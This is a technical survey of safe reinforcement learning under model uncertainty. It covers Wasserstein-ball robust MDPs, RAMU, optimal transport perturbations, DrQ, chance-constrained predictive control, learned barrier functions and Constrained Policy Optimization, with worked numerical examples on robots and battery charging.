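A test covers only the conditions it was run in, so results from 149 episodes on a dry floor do not carry over to a robot on a wet floor. Mazumdar, Hou and Wisniewski (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes*, check a fixed policy against many possible environments by calculation. They start from a nominal transition model, which gives the probability of each next state, and draw a Wasserstein ball around it for every state and action. They then compute an upper bound on the worst-case probability that the policy reaches an unsafe state before its goal.

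For example, suppose that at each step a robot in a corridor reaches its goal with probability 0.95, stays in the corridor with probability 0.04 and falls down a stairwell with probability 0.01. The probability S that it eventually falls satisfies S = 0.01 + 0.04S, so S is 1.04%. Now suppose an opponent can shift each step's distribution by a Wasserstein distance of up to 0.02. The stairwell, corridor and goal lie in a line in that order, one unit apart. The most damaging shift moves 0.02 of the probability from staying to falling, which gives S = 0.03 + 0.02S, or 3.06%. The policy therefore meets a 2% limit under the nominal model but fails the robust version.

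The same idea works for any cost. Let Q_c(s, a) be the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and let V_c(s′) be its average over the policy's actions in s′. The worst-case Bellman equation is

Q_c(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ sup { E[V_c(s′)] : s′ has distribution p, p in 𝒫(s, a) }

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of plausible next-state distributions. The ordinary Bellman equation uses a single p. An algorithm can solve either one by starting from a guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, because each pass shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ. If the only cost is 1 for entering an unsafe state that ends the episode, and there is no discounting, the worst-case cost is the worst-case probability of a violation.

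A *robust constrained Markov decision process* maximises the worst-case reward subject to a worst-case cost of at most L. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, trace the problem to two 2020 papers, one by Russel and colleagues and one by Mankowitz and colleagues. The environment that is worst for reward may differ from the one that is worst for cost, and the constraint has to hold even if the two are incompatible.

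The equation depends on an assumption called *rectangularity*, which lets the opponent choose the worst distribution separately at each state and action. Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, proved in 2005 that step-by-step calculation works under this assumption, according to *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026). Wiesemann and colleagues later relaxed the assumption so that the opponent makes one choice per state, covering all the actions there.

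Rectangularity can make risk estimates too high. Suppose a drone flies through ten gaps. A west wind creates a 2% chance of a collision at each of the first five, and an east wind does the same at each of the last five. If the wind blows one way throughout, the chance of a collision is 9.6%. A rectangular set lets the opponent reverse the wind halfway, which raises the chance to 18.3%.

### Risk-averse model uncertainty

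Searching for the worst transition model throughout training is expensive. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the search with a method they call RAMU. They place a probability distribution over transition models and give extra weight to the models with the worst consequences. The algorithm has five steps:

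1. The agent runs its current policy in a single training environment and stores every transition from a state s to a next state s′.
2. For each stored transition, the algorithm draws five random perturbations x and computes the altered next states s + (s′ − s)(1 + x). In the experiments, this stretches or shrinks each coordinate's change by up to 20%, and by 10% on average.
3. It estimates the total future cost from each altered state and sorts the five estimates from highest to lowest.
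4. It takes a weighted average. The weights in the experiments work out at about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%, with the most weight on the highest cost.
5. It trains the cost estimator to predict this average, trains the reward estimator in the same way with the most weight on the lowest reward, and updates the policy with an ordinary safe learning algorithm.

If the five cost estimates are 30, 20, 18, 16 and 16, their plain average is 20 and their weighted average is 23.7. The policy update therefore uses a higher cost for the action than it would if it were based on the training environment alone.

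Queeney and Benosman prove that this weighting is equivalent to a distributionally robust problem in which an opponent may make harsh transition models more likely but cannot introduce a model that the original distribution rules out. The guarantee therefore depends on the designer's choice of distribution. That distribution represents differences between training and later use that more data would not remove, so the protection stays the same as the agent learns. Queeney and Benosman leave to future work the uncertainty that comes from limited data, which matters most early in training.

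The RAMU study trained policies on five simulated balancing and walking tasks for a million steps each, then tested them under changed physics. A policy counted as safe if at most 100 of the 1,000 steps in an episode were unsafe. RAMU policies met this limit in 80% of test cases, compared with 51% for standard safe reinforcement learning. A version that used the plain average of the five estimates met it in 74%, so most of the gain came from perturbing the data and the rest from the extra weight on bad outcomes.

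### Worst-case perturbations and the cost of training

*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the random perturbations with ones chosen to be harmful. It considers all transition models within a given transport cost of the training environment, a set that generalises the Wasserstein ball. It proves that the worst of these models is equivalent to moving each observed next state in the most damaging direction, with a limit on the average movement. One neural network learns the movements that raise cost most, and another learns those that lower reward most. The average movement in the experiments was 2%. As in RAMU, the altered states are used only in the calculations, and the agent never visits them.

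The table compares both methods with two established ones. Domain randomisation trains the agent in many simulated versions of the environment. Adversarial training replaces some of the agent's actions during training with actions chosen to increase cost. The table reports reward and cost relative to standard safe reinforcement learning.

| Method | Test cases within the limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
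| Standard safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation, varying a different parameter from the test | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Domain randomisation, varying the same parameter as the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial training, 5% of actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Optimal Transport Perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversarial training, 10% of actions | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |

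Optimal Transport Perturbations and the stronger form of adversarial training reached almost the same final scores, but their training runs were very different. On the four-legged walking tasks, adversarial training produced final policies with almost no cost, yet it had the highest total cost during training because the adversary actually interfered with the robot. Optimal Transport Perturbations had the lowest total cost during training. One likely reason is that pessimistic cost estimates made the intermediate policies more cautious too. But this result comes from five simulated tasks. No theorem limits the cost of the intermediate policies, and Queeney and colleagues state that they do not directly address safe exploration.

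### Finding the best policy under a worst-case constraint

Primal-dual methods, which penalize the agent by λ per unit of cost, work for ordinary constrained problems because of *strong duality*, which means that with the right λ, the best achievable value is the same as in the original problem. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen et al., 2025) shows that strong duality can fail when the constraint has to hold in the worst case.

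Their counterexample has two states, which we can think of as a machine in operation and in maintenance. The machine earns 1 for each step in operation, and the constraint requires a minimum discounted amount of maintenance. A request for maintenance succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and the discount factor is 0.5. Ma and colleagues set the minimum at 1, but no policy can guarantee more than 2/9. The problem also appears when the minimum is attainable. With a minimum of 0.1, the best single policy requests maintenance at 42% of opportunities and guarantees a reward of 1.727. No fine leads to this policy, because under any fine the highest-scoring policy either always requests maintenance or never does.

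Zhang and colleagues had restored strong duality a year earlier by allowing mixed policies, which pick one policy at random at the start of each episode and follow it to the end. In the machine example, a mixed policy that always requests maintenance in 45% of episodes and never requests it in the other 55% meets the constraint on average and guarantees a reward of 1.755. The two papers are consistent because they allow different kinds of policy. Mixed policies are questionable for safety, though, because more than half the episodes in this example use a policy that violates the constraint on its own.

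Zhang and colleagues also found a case where robustness is very easy to compute. Suppose that with probability β the opponent may send the agent anywhere, and that there is a fail state with no further reward. The opponent always chooses the fail state, which contributes nothing, so the value is

V(s) = r + γ(1 − β) E[V(s′)]

This is an ordinary Bellman equation with a smaller discount factor. In a simulated car race, lowering the factor from 0.95 to 0.90 cut the effective planning horizon from 20 steps to 10. The resulting policies stayed within limits on slow driving and driving near the edge under more changes to the car's power, inertia, brakes and steering. For general sets of transition models, Zhang and colleagues proved that the usual approach of choosing the best action separately in each state does not extend to the combined problem.

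### Work from 2025 and 2026

Ma and colleagues do not use penalties. When the current policy violates a constraint in the worst case, their algorithm updates the policy to reduce that violation, and it improves reward only when the policy meets every constraint. In a small grid world, it learned a longer route that stayed safe on slippery ground, while the non-robust version took the shortest route. Their theoretical guarantee, which they corrected after a public review, allows the final policy to violate a constraint by an amount proportional to the size of the set of transition models, so protecting against a wider range of environments weakens the guarantee.

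*SPiDR* combines domain randomisation with a pessimistic safety constraint that allows for the gap between the simulator and the real machine. Its tests included two real robot platforms. *Fuz-RL* (2026) divides the set of transition models into nested levels of increasing radius to keep the calculation manageable. In gradient methods, changing the policy can also change which transition model is worst. Hafsi and colleagues address this by deriving exact slopes for Wasserstein sets, including cases where several models tie for the worst, but they do not include a safety constraint.

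Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) argue in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* that a fixed set of distributions is the wrong model when the environment reacts to the agent. For example, another driver may move to block a self-driving car that merges aggressively, or speed up if the car hesitates. Ganguly et al. model these reactions as an adversary's policy and learn from the agent's own episodes.

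Their guarantee covers training as well as the final policy. The policies' total constraint violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, and a good episode cannot cancel out a bad one. The total can still become large. If it grew as 10√T over T episodes, the average per episode would fall from 1 after 100 episodes to 0.1 after 10,000, but the total would rise from 100 to 1,000. Their bound on lost reward also grows exponentially with episode length.

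### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What the guarantee covers | When it starts | Data behind it | Who bears earlier violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a trained policy | One policy's violation rate under the test conditions | After the last test episode | Episodes run by the trained policy | Anyone exposed to training or the test |
| Candidate selection and safety test | No more harm than the initial policy causes, with probability 1 − δ | Before the new policy first runs | Records of the initial policy | People already exposed to the initial policy |
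| Robust training | Worst-case expected cost over a chosen set of environments | When training has converged | Training data and the designer's choice of set | Anyone exposed to training |
| Distributionally robust chance constraint during training | The probability of a violation while the agent learns | Once the agent has enough data for its first margin | The agent's own data so far | Anyone exposed to the initial data collection |

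A test of the finished policy needs the fewest assumptions. The episodes must be independent and resemble the conditions of later use, but the tester needs no transition model, ambiguity set or theory of how the policy learned. The test also applies to the exact neural network that will control the machine, whereas theorems about robust training apply to ideal cost estimates, which a real network may not have learned accurately. The designer may also have chosen too small a set of environments. A test can reveal either problem, as well as a software bug. Even the two robust methods from 2023 exceeded the limit in 13% and 20% of test cases.

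Testing also need not cause much harm, because one violation is enough to fail the 149-episode test and the tester can stop there. A policy that crashes in one episode out of five will on average crash by the fifth episode, destroying one robot.

A controller can do far more harm during training than during the final test. A clean test result is useful to a customer who buys the finished controller, but by then the laboratory has already lost any robots that crashed during training.

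The candidate-and-test design can also protect the laboratory if the developer repeats it for every policy update, because each new policy then has to pass the test before it runs. The initial policy must already be acceptable, and every repetition adds another chance δ of a mistake. Learning can also be slow, since the agent has to keep using the old policy until it has enough data to justify a new one.

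## Tightening the constraint by the worst-case model error

Kandel and Moura use a Wasserstein ball to set a safety margin from a learning agent's own past errors. They apply this method to value learning and to predictive control, in which the agent plans ahead with a learned model.

### Distributionally robust Q-learning

Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Apart from occasional exploration, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. A deep Q-network stores these estimates in a neural network. Kandel and Moura's version, distributionally robust Q-learning (DrQ), adds a safety margin in six steps:

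1. The agent learns one value function for reward and a separate one, Q_c, for each constraint.
2. After each move from state s to state s′, the algorithm computes the *temporal-difference error* of Q_c. This is the gap between the old prediction and a new one that includes the cost just observed: e = c(s, a) + γQ_c(s′, a′) − Q_c(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action.
3. The algorithm treats these errors as samples of model error and places a Wasserstein ball of radius r around them.
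4. It finds the offset q, the smallest margin that covers the error with probability at least 1 − η under every distribution in the ball. This takes the small convex program that Duan and colleagues devised for wind forecasts.
5. The agent counts an action as feasible only if Q_c(s, a) ≤ L − q. It chooses from the feasible actions even when it explores at random.
6. As the value function improves, the algorithm recomputes q, and the tightened limit L − q moves back towards L.

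Suppose that Q_c predicts the battery's voltage and that every error so far has been 0.1 volts in size. Let r be 0.002 volts and η be 0.02. To break the constraint, the opponent has to move 2% of the errors from 0.1 to q, which shifts the errors by an average of 0.02 × (q − 0.1). This average exceeds the limit r when q is above 0.2, so the agent accepts only currents with a predicted voltage of 3.4 volts or less.

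If the agent picks a current predicted to reach that boundary and the prediction is 0.15 volts too low, the voltage reaches 3.55. This crosses the artificial limit but not the real one at 3.6, and the algorithm can learn from the new error. Later, when the errors have shrunk to 0.02 volts and r to 0.0005, q falls to 0.045 and the agent can go up to 3.555 volts. The buffer works when the agent approaches the limit gradually, but a current that raises the voltage 0.3 volts above the prediction takes the agent past both limits at once.

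### The battery-charging test

Kandel and Moura ran DrQ ten times on the simulated battery charger, for 25 episodes each, with a limit of 3.6 volts and η = 0.02. They left out the first episode of each run, which has no margin. Three of the other 240 exploratory episodes broke the limit. DrQ was generally safer than a deep Q-network that loses reward whenever the voltage is too high.

Three violations in 240 episodes is a rate of 1.25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3% to 3.6%, so the true rate could be well above 2%. Bringing the top of the interval below 2% would take about 1,350 episodes at the same observed rate. Even this calculation treats the episodes as independent, although the 24 episodes in a run come from one agent.

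The comparison with η is also loose, because DrQ applies its constraint at each of the many decisions in an episode. A 2% chance of violation at each of 20 independent decisions would lead to at least one violation in about a third of episodes. DrQ had violations in far fewer episodes than that, which suggests that its margin was larger than necessary for most of the run.

If all ten excluded episodes had broken the limit, the total would be 13 violations in 250 episodes, or 5.2%. An operator with one real battery cannot exclude the first episode, because a voltage spike in that episode does as much damage as a later one.

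### Gaps in the DrQ guarantee

After the unprotected first episode, the agent has a margin, but it may be so large that no action is feasible. The agent must then take the action with the lowest predicted constraint cost. But this choice relies on the same predictions whose poor accuracy made the margin large.

Kandel and Moura call the guarantee idealised because temporal-difference errors are not true model errors, which measure the difference between a prediction and what happened. A temporal-difference error includes only one observed cost and otherwise compares two predictions, which may both be wrong in the same way.

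Suppose a high current causes a violation three steps later, and Q_c starts at zero everywhere. On the first two steps, the agent observes no cost and predicts none for the future, so both errors are zero. Yet the prediction is wrong by almost the full cost of the violation.

Small errors can also hide a large one. If the temporal-difference error equals b at every step, the prediction of total cost is wrong by

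b + γb + γ²b + … = b / (1 − γ)

With b = 0.02 and γ = 0.9, the prediction is off by 0.2, ten times the error the algorithm records. A ball around the recorded errors may contain their true distribution and still give an offset that is much too small. Setting γ to zero removes this problem, because the value function then predicts only the immediate cost. However, it also means that the value function ignores delayed harm.

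### Planning with a learned model

Predictive control provides the real prediction errors that the algorithm uses. At each step, the controller uses a model to simulate possible action sequences over the next N steps. It selects the best sequence that satisfies the constraints, applies only the first action, and plans again from the new state.

*Safe Zero-Shot Model-Based Learning and Control* (Kandel and Moura, 2020) uses this scheme to control a system within a single episode. The controller starts with a randomly initialised neural network, no earlier data, and one known safe action for the first step. After each step, it retrains the network and compares the network's predictions with all the observations so far.

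For a constraint of the form g(x, u) ≤ 0, where x is the state and u the action, the error of a prediction j steps ahead is

R_j = g(x_{k+j}, u_{k+j}) − g(x̂_{k+j}, u_{k+j})

Here x is the measured state, and x̂ is the state that the network predicts from x_k and the actions the controller actually took. Errors can build up because the network uses each prediction as an input to the next. A model that underestimates the rise in voltage by 0.005 volts each second will be 0.04 volts too low after eight seconds. The algorithm therefore collects a separate set of errors for each number of steps ahead and uses them to compute the offsets.

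Since early predictions are poor, the controller starts by planning one step ahead and lengthens its plans as data accumulate. In the battery study, it reaches its full horizon of eight steps after 52 seconds. To explore, the controller plans two paths, one with the intended actions and one with random noise added to them, and both must satisfy the tightened constraint. If it added the noise after planning, the guarantee would not cover the action it took.

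These errors are a better basis for a margin than temporal-difference errors because they come from comparing predictions with measurements. They still somewhat understate the model's error, since the network trains on the same observations used to calculate them. A network can fit a few dozen observations closely and then predict badly at an untested current.

An old error may also understate the present one if the system changes, for example as a battery ages. Kandel and Moura suggest enlarging each recorded error by Ck, where k is its age in steps and C is the most that the constraint value can drift in one step. If C is 0.0001 volts, an error from 100 steps ago is enlarged by 0.01 volts.

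### Results for the battery and the vehicle

In the battery study, the controller had 500 one-second steps to charge a cell from 20% to 80%, with a limit of 3.6 volts and η = 0.025. In the vehicle study, a simulated car half a metre long had to cross a 100-metre square without hitting obstacles. The objective favoured driving diagonally across the square regardless of obstacles, and η was 0.005. In both studies, Kandel and Moura ran the robust controller ten times and compared it with the same controller without a margin.

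| Measure | Battery, robust | Battery, no margin | Vehicle, robust | Vehicle, no margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Steps in violation | 34 of 5,000 (0.68%) | 611 of 5,000 (12.22%) | 1 of 1,604 (0.06%) | 97 of 1,868 (5.2%) |
| Largest violation | 0.169 V | 0.168 V | 0.04 m | 2.63 m |

In the battery study, the margin reduced violations by a factor of 18, but charging took about 4% longer. The margin lowered the average peak voltage by 43 millivolts but did not lower the highest peak. One robust run accounted for 20 of the 34 violating steps and broke the limit 4% of the time, more than the permitted 2.5%.

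Seven of the ten battery runs contained a violation, compared with three of the 240 DrQ episodes. These counts are not directly comparable, because the predictive controller's count includes the first seconds of learning, while the DrQ count excludes the whole first episode. A permitted rate of 2.5% per step also allows an average of 12.5 violating steps in a 500-step run, so someone who needs most runs to be free of violations would have to choose a much smaller η.

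The vehicle's one violation took it less than four centimetres into the edge of an obstacle. Without the margin, one car drove more than two and a half metres into an obstacle before correcting its course. Ten runs are too few for a precise estimate, however, because one failure in ten is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%. The vehicle controller also used only one-step errors, assuming that errors did not grow with the length of the prediction. This assumption held in the simulation but may not hold in a car whose errors accumulate.

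In a further battery experiment, the computed offset briefly reached 14.24 volts at the start, although the voltage limit was only 3.6. No current could satisfy such a constraint, so Kandel and Moura capped the offset at 0.4 volts. With the cap, the voltage exceeded the limit in two early peaks and never again. They warn that the safety properties may not be reliable when the cap applies. It applies when the model is least accurate, which is also when a learning agent most needs the safety guarantee.

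### Known dynamics and a Gaussian margin

An agent that knows the dynamics in advance avoids this early gap. Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control*, assume an exactly known linear system:

s_{t+1} = As_t + Ba_t

A is a matrix that describes how the current state affects the next one, and B does the same for the action. The agent can calculate the physical consequences of every action, but it still has to learn which behaviour earns the most reward.

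In this method, a learning policy proposes a Gaussian distribution over actions, and a *safety guide* searches for the closest distribution that meets a set of chance constraints. If the proposal is already safe, the guide leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it can shift the average action, narrow the random spread, or do both.

For each limit, the guide requires the predicted average state to stay at least

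Φ⁻¹(1 − η/m) × σ

away from the limit. Here σ is the standard deviation of the state in the direction of the limit, m is the number of limits, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The experiment used η = 0.01 and three limits, which gives a margin of 2.71σ. A margin that had to hold for every distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would be 17.3σ.

The smaller margin is justified because the algorithm generates all the randomness. It draws its actions from a Gaussian, and a linear system turns Gaussian actions into Gaussian states. The state distribution is therefore known, so the method needs no ambiguity set. The smaller margin would no longer be justified if the system matrices were wrong or if wind pushed the machine.

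The guide plans only a fraction of a second ahead. A quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, might stay above the ground throughout a short plan but end it falling too fast to avoid hitting it. Each plan must therefore end, with probability at least 1 − η, in a *terminal safe set*, a set of states from which some sequence of actions can keep the system safe indefinitely.

Pfrommer and colleagues show that the expected number of unsafe states over T training steps is at most ηT, because the probability of an unsafe state at each step is at most η. This argument applies only while the planning problem remains solvable. When it is not, the guide relaxes its constraints and penalises the excess.

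With η = 0.01 and a million training steps, the bound allows 10,000 unsafe states, but the simulated quadrotor entered none. This is in large part because the experiment added a second margin by slightly shrinking the safe sets, which left the guide room to recover after an unlucky action. The simulation followed the linear equations exactly, so it did not test what happens when the model is wrong.

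The guide can also become unnecessary. During training, the learning policy loses reward in proportion to the difference between its proposal and the guide's correction. Under idealised assumptions, the best policy for this objective needs no corrections. In tests without the guide, the trained policy kept the quadrotor in the air for all 250 steps of an episode. The reported results come from the best five of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

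### Learning inside the planner

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MPC and Chance Constraint* (Kordabad, Wisniewski and Gros, 2022) uses Q-learning to tune the parameters of the planner itself, a predictive controller. The controller optimises its plan while limiting the constraint's worst-case CVaR over distributions in a Wasserstein ball around the observed disturbances. The paper demonstrates the method on a simulated wheeled robot that plans a path around obstacles.

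The ball here describes random disturbances acting on a system with a given model, whereas the ball in DrQ describes errors in a cost function that is still changing. Every policy that Q-learning tries includes the robust constraint, so poor parameters should make the robot inefficient before they make it unsafe. This protection depends on a sound model and on disturbance data that represent deployment conditions.

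In *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions*, Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri (2025) tune a planner in a similar way but replace the probabilistic constraint with a *control barrier function*, a function h(s) that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller must limit how fast h falls, so it has to slow down as it approaches the boundary. Designers usually set this limit by hand, but their method also learns it, in some versions with a neural network. They tested the method on a point mass whose acceleration the agent controls, with fixed and moving obstacles.

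### Learned barrier functions

A barrier function is hard to write down for an unfamiliar environment. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn both the barrier function and the dynamics. Their method, PECTS, trains several neural networks, each of which predicts an average next state and a spread around it. It accepts an action only if

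h(average next state) − 0.95 h(s) − K × (predicted spread) ≥ 0

where K is the most that h can change per unit of distance. They build the network for h so that K cannot exceed 1.

Suppose h is 0.5 now, and the model predicts 0.49 at the average next state with a spread of 0.01. The left-hand side is 0.49 − 0.475 − 0.01 = 0.005, so the action passes. But this calculation uses the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. Kaypak and colleagues prove that the true system meets the barrier condition if the left-hand side is at least K times the combined error in the predicted average and the predicted spread. If those errors total 0.01, this action has too little slack.

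That requirement is another form of constraint tightening. DrQ estimates the largest plausible error from data and subtracts it. PECTS instead uses a training objective that encourages the networks to leave some slack on visited states, but nothing ensures that the slack is large enough elsewhere.

A program uses readings from a laser scanner with a range of five metres to label nearby states as safe or unsafe, so the robot can learn that a wall is dangerous without hitting it. To explore safely, an agent needs to know which states are unsafe before it visits them. A sensor can provide this information for hazards it can detect from a distance, but a battery has no equivalent sensor for the voltage that an untried current will produce.

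Early in training, the planner sometimes finds no acceptable sequence of actions. After five failed attempts, it enters a recovery mode that ignores reward and maximizes the model's predicted safety margin. This fallback is more deliberate than DrQ's, but it too depends on a model that has just proved inadequate. Recovery became rare as training went on.

Kaypak and colleagues tested PECTS on two tasks with each of three simulated robots. They trained five policies for each of the six settings and ran each policy for 200 episodes. PECTS was the only method with no violations in any setting. When a simulated car had to follow a circle, a similar planner that used a learned safety classifier and a large penalty kept 89.5% of episodes safe.

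These results describe the trained policies only. The study does not give a count of violations for the 500 training episodes that came before.

The study also calculates bounds on the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps. One bound, which uses only the range of h and its variance, stayed close to 100% throughout an example episode in which the car never left the safe set. A sharper bound for Gaussian disturbances was close to zero when looking 25 steps ahead, but rose near walls when looking 40 or 50 steps ahead. Since each step lasts 0.02 seconds, the useful guarantee covers half a second of a 20-second episode. The calculation used the true distribution of the disturbances, which a learning agent would not have.

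### Other recent margins

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 are designed to get a useful margin from less data. *Distributionally robust two-stage model predictive control* (2026) measures the Wasserstein distance by how a disturbance affects the constraints. For a car beside a wall, an error towards the wall counts for more than an error along it, and the worst case concentrates on the dangerous direction. The guarantee assumes that the Wasserstein ball contains the true distribution.

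*Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* (2025) simplifies planning by rewriting nonlinear dynamics in a larger set of variables that behave almost linearly. It then uses a Wasserstein ball to tighten the limits on the planned states.

*Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) addresses the shortage of early data most directly. An adaptive controller estimates unmodelled effects and counteracts them quickly enough to keep the real system near its planned path. A known bound on the remaining deviation sets the ambiguity radius for the system, so the planner needs no samples of model error. The bound holds only if the system behaves as the controller's design assumes, so the method relies on engineering knowledge instead of data about model error. The planner still needs samples to set a second radius, for uncertainty about the environment.

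*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) replaces the ambiguity set with adaptive conformal prediction. Basic conformal prediction sets the margin at a high percentile of past errors. The adaptive version widens the margin after a miss (an error larger than the margin) and narrows it after a run of successes. In general, this controls the long-run frequency of misses even when the errors change over time, as they do during training, but the misses can still cluster at the beginning.

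Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, criticise earlier constraint tightening as too conservative. Their algorithm draws many possible versions of the dynamics that fit the data and requires the policy to satisfy a slightly tightened cost limit in every one. If at least one version is close enough to reality, the policy is safe in reality too. The number of versions M needed for this, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

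M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−d(½B² + φ)))

where d is the number of state variables, B limits how far the true dynamics can differ from a prior model, and φ grows as the required closeness increases. With B = 2, φ = 1 and δ = 0.02, two state variables need about 1,600 versions and four need about 640,000. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and find that far fewer are enough in practice. A run with fewer versions loses the formal guarantee, however.

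The method also explores more selectively than random noise. The policy must visit states where the model is uncertain enough for new data to be informative, but it can otherwise maximize reward. The method worked both in simulation and on real robots. Its guarantee holds in every episode but limits expected cost, so it does not directly limit the probability of a violation.

Jesawada, Acernese and colleagues (2025), in *DR-PETS*, use a Wasserstein ball to choose plans whose reward is less sensitive to errors in the learned model, but they include no safety constraint and leave that to future work. They average the predicted reward over several neural networks and subtract r times a measure of how strongly that reward responds to changes in the networks. They trained the model in an unmodified environment and tested the planner in altered ones, where the improvement was marginal for a pendulum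 and clearer for a pole balanced on a cart.

### Prior knowledge and computing cost

| Method | Needed before learning | Source of the margin | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | No model, but an unprotected first episode | Temporal-difference errors | A small convex program for each constraint |
| Kandel and Moura's predictive controller | One safe first action | Prediction errors of the learned model | 250,000 candidate plans per step in the battery study |
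| Kordabad and colleagues | A system model and disturbance samples | Worst-case CVaR over a Wasserstein ball | An optimisation problem at every step |
| Pfrommer and colleagues | The exact linear dynamics and a terminal safe set | The policy's own random actions | A convex problem at every training step, none afterwards |
| Kaypak and colleagues | A sensor that labels nearby states | The model's predicted spread and learned slack | Batches of simulated plans at every step, even after training |
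| Vignola and colleagues | A prior model with a known error bound and a safe starting policy | A tightened limit on every sampled model | Simulating the policy in all sampled models |

Methods that need little prior knowledge tend to offer the least protection at the start. DrQ has an unprotected episode, the predictive controller has a capped offset, and PECTS has a recovery mode. Pfrommer and colleagues' method can protect the first step because someone has already identified the system. The choice of method depends on whether the system can be identified beforehand. An engineer can often write down a good linear model of a quadrotor near hover, but not of a battery whose internal chemistry varies from cell to cell.

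The robust calculation takes little time. In the battery study, it added an average of 87 milliseconds to each step, bringing the total to 0.55 seconds, which fits within the one-second interval between decisions. Most of that time went on planning, which the controller would have to do even without a margin. DrQ avoids the planning time because it only looks up the estimated value of each action.

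Planning could be too slow for systems that need frequent decisions. The vehicle controller compared 750,000 candidate plans of up to 12 steps, 4.5 times as many simulated steps as in the battery study, and had to make a new decision every 0.2 seconds. If computing time grew in proportion to the number of steps, each decision would take about two seconds, ten times too long for a real car. Kandel and Moura had not optimised their code, so faster software could shorten this time. Vignola and colleagues avoid the problem by doing the heavy computation when they update the policy, which can then choose each action without solving a new planning problem.

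## Limiting tail risk at each policy update

Planners and barrier functions check actions one at a time. A learning algorithm can instead apply the safety limit whenever it updates the policy, so the agent needs no extra computation between actions. The algorithm then has to use data collected under an older policy to predict how risky a new one will be.

### Policy gradients and the trust region

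A neural-network policy has thousands of adjustable weights. *Policy-gradient* methods run the policy for a batch of episodes, estimate how a small change in each weight would affect the expected return J, and shift the weights in the direction that raises it. The estimate uses the identity

∇J = E[ R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

where R is the total reward of an episode. The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which to change the weights to make action a more likely in state s. Multiplying by R gives high-reward episodes more influence, so the actions in those episodes become more likely.

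An episode's total reward R depends on luck and on all of the agent's actions, so it is a noisy measure of any single action. Most algorithms reduce this noise by replacing R with the *advantage* A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in the same state. If the average return from a state is 10 and the average return after taking one action there is 12, that action has an advantage of 2.

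The batch covers only the states that the current policy visits. A very different policy could reach other states, where the estimates may be badly wrong. *Trust-region* methods therefore keep the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities below a small number κ. With κ = 0.01, one update can move a 50/50 choice between two actions to about 57/43.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

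Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, added a safety limit to this scheme. Their algorithm, CPO, chooses each new policy by solving

maximise E[A(s, a)] subject to J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ L and average divergence ≤ κ

Here π_k is the current policy and A_c is the advantage computed for cost instead of reward. The states come from the current policy and the actions from the new one. The left side of the cost constraint is the current policy's expected cost plus the predicted change. If the current policy's expected cost is 22 and the limit is 25, the predicted change can be at most 3.

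This prediction ignores the fact that the new policy will visit different states. Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on the resulting error:

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ L + √(2κ) γ A_max / (1 − γ)²

A_max is the size of the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state. The excess does not build up from one update to the next, because each update starts from the current policy's cost.

However, the bound is loose. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the extra term is 1,400 × A_max. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is useless once A_max reaches about 0.07. The trust region does not keep A_max small, because it limits the average policy change over visited states, and the policy can still change a lot in states it rarely visits. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that guarantees the constraint exactly, but its steps would be too small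 for practical use.

Primal-dual methods raise the penalty for unsafe behaviour only after the cost exceeds the limit, whereas CPO calculates a new penalty at each update so that the predicted cost meets the limit. It then shortens the step if the estimated cost still exceeds the limit. If no policy inside the trust region can meet the limit, CPO ignores reward for that update and only reduces cost. For extra margin, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

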